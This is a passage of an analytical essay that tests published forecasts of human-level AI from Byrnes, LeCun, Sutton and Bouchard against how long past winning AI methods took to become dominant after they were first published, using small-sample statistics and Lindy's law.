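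Six of the 11 winning ideas were already in print ten years before they became dominant. The true share may be higher, because the sample omits slow ideas from recent years that have yet to become dominant. If a successor takes over in 2036, it would not be surprising if its first paper was already published but unread in 2026. Bouchard thought the chance that such a paper exists was basically unknowable, but the historical share offers limited evidence.

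### Whether the record supports the published estimates

Byrnes gives even odds to a lag of seven years or less, which is close to what the cases show. Five of the 11 winners (45%) were that quick, and the survival estimate for recent ideas gives 69%. But 11 cases are so few that a standard 95% interval around 45% runs from about 21% to 72%, even if we treat them as independent. On this record, seven years looks like an ordinary time for a new method to reach dominant use, though not necessarily to reach human-level AI.

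The record looks better for Bouchard on human-level AI, but it is weak evidence. Ten of the 11 winning ideas were published at least seven years ago. If LLMs fall short, as the forecast assumes, none of the ten produced human-level AI within seven years. At the usual 95% level, no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Also, a successor is by definition the idea that works, so the failure of other ideas is little guide to how quickly it would produce human-level AI.

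The range of 5 to 25 years in *Foom & Doom 1* holds up fairly well. The transformer was eight years old when Byrnes published the range in 2025. Lindy's law gives a 53% chance that a successor reaches scale between 2030 and 2050 if the lag is three years, 69% if it is seven, and 38% if it is 20. The average is 54%, which fits the word "probably". Byrnes reached the range differently. He argued against ruling out 2030, noting that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years and that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012. He doubted anything sooner because of his own view of where the research stood.

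LeCun's and Sutton's dates are harder to check against past lags, because every winning idea took either at most seven years or at least 19. LeCun's minimum of 12 years from his 2022 paper and Sutton's 18 years to even odds both fall in between.

Bouchard's figure of under 0.1% for AGI by the end of 2032, six years away, depends on much more than long lags. If nobody has published the key idea yet, a successor has a 25% chance of reaching scale in time under the three-year lag and no chance under the seven-year and 20-year lags, for an average of 8%. For the chance of AGI to be below 0.1%, a successor that had just reached scale would have to have less than about a one in 80 chance of being human-level by then, and LLMs would have to have almost no chance of getting there on their own. Bouchard may be right about both, but would have to support them with evidence about what these systems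 can do, because the historical lags are not evidence for either.
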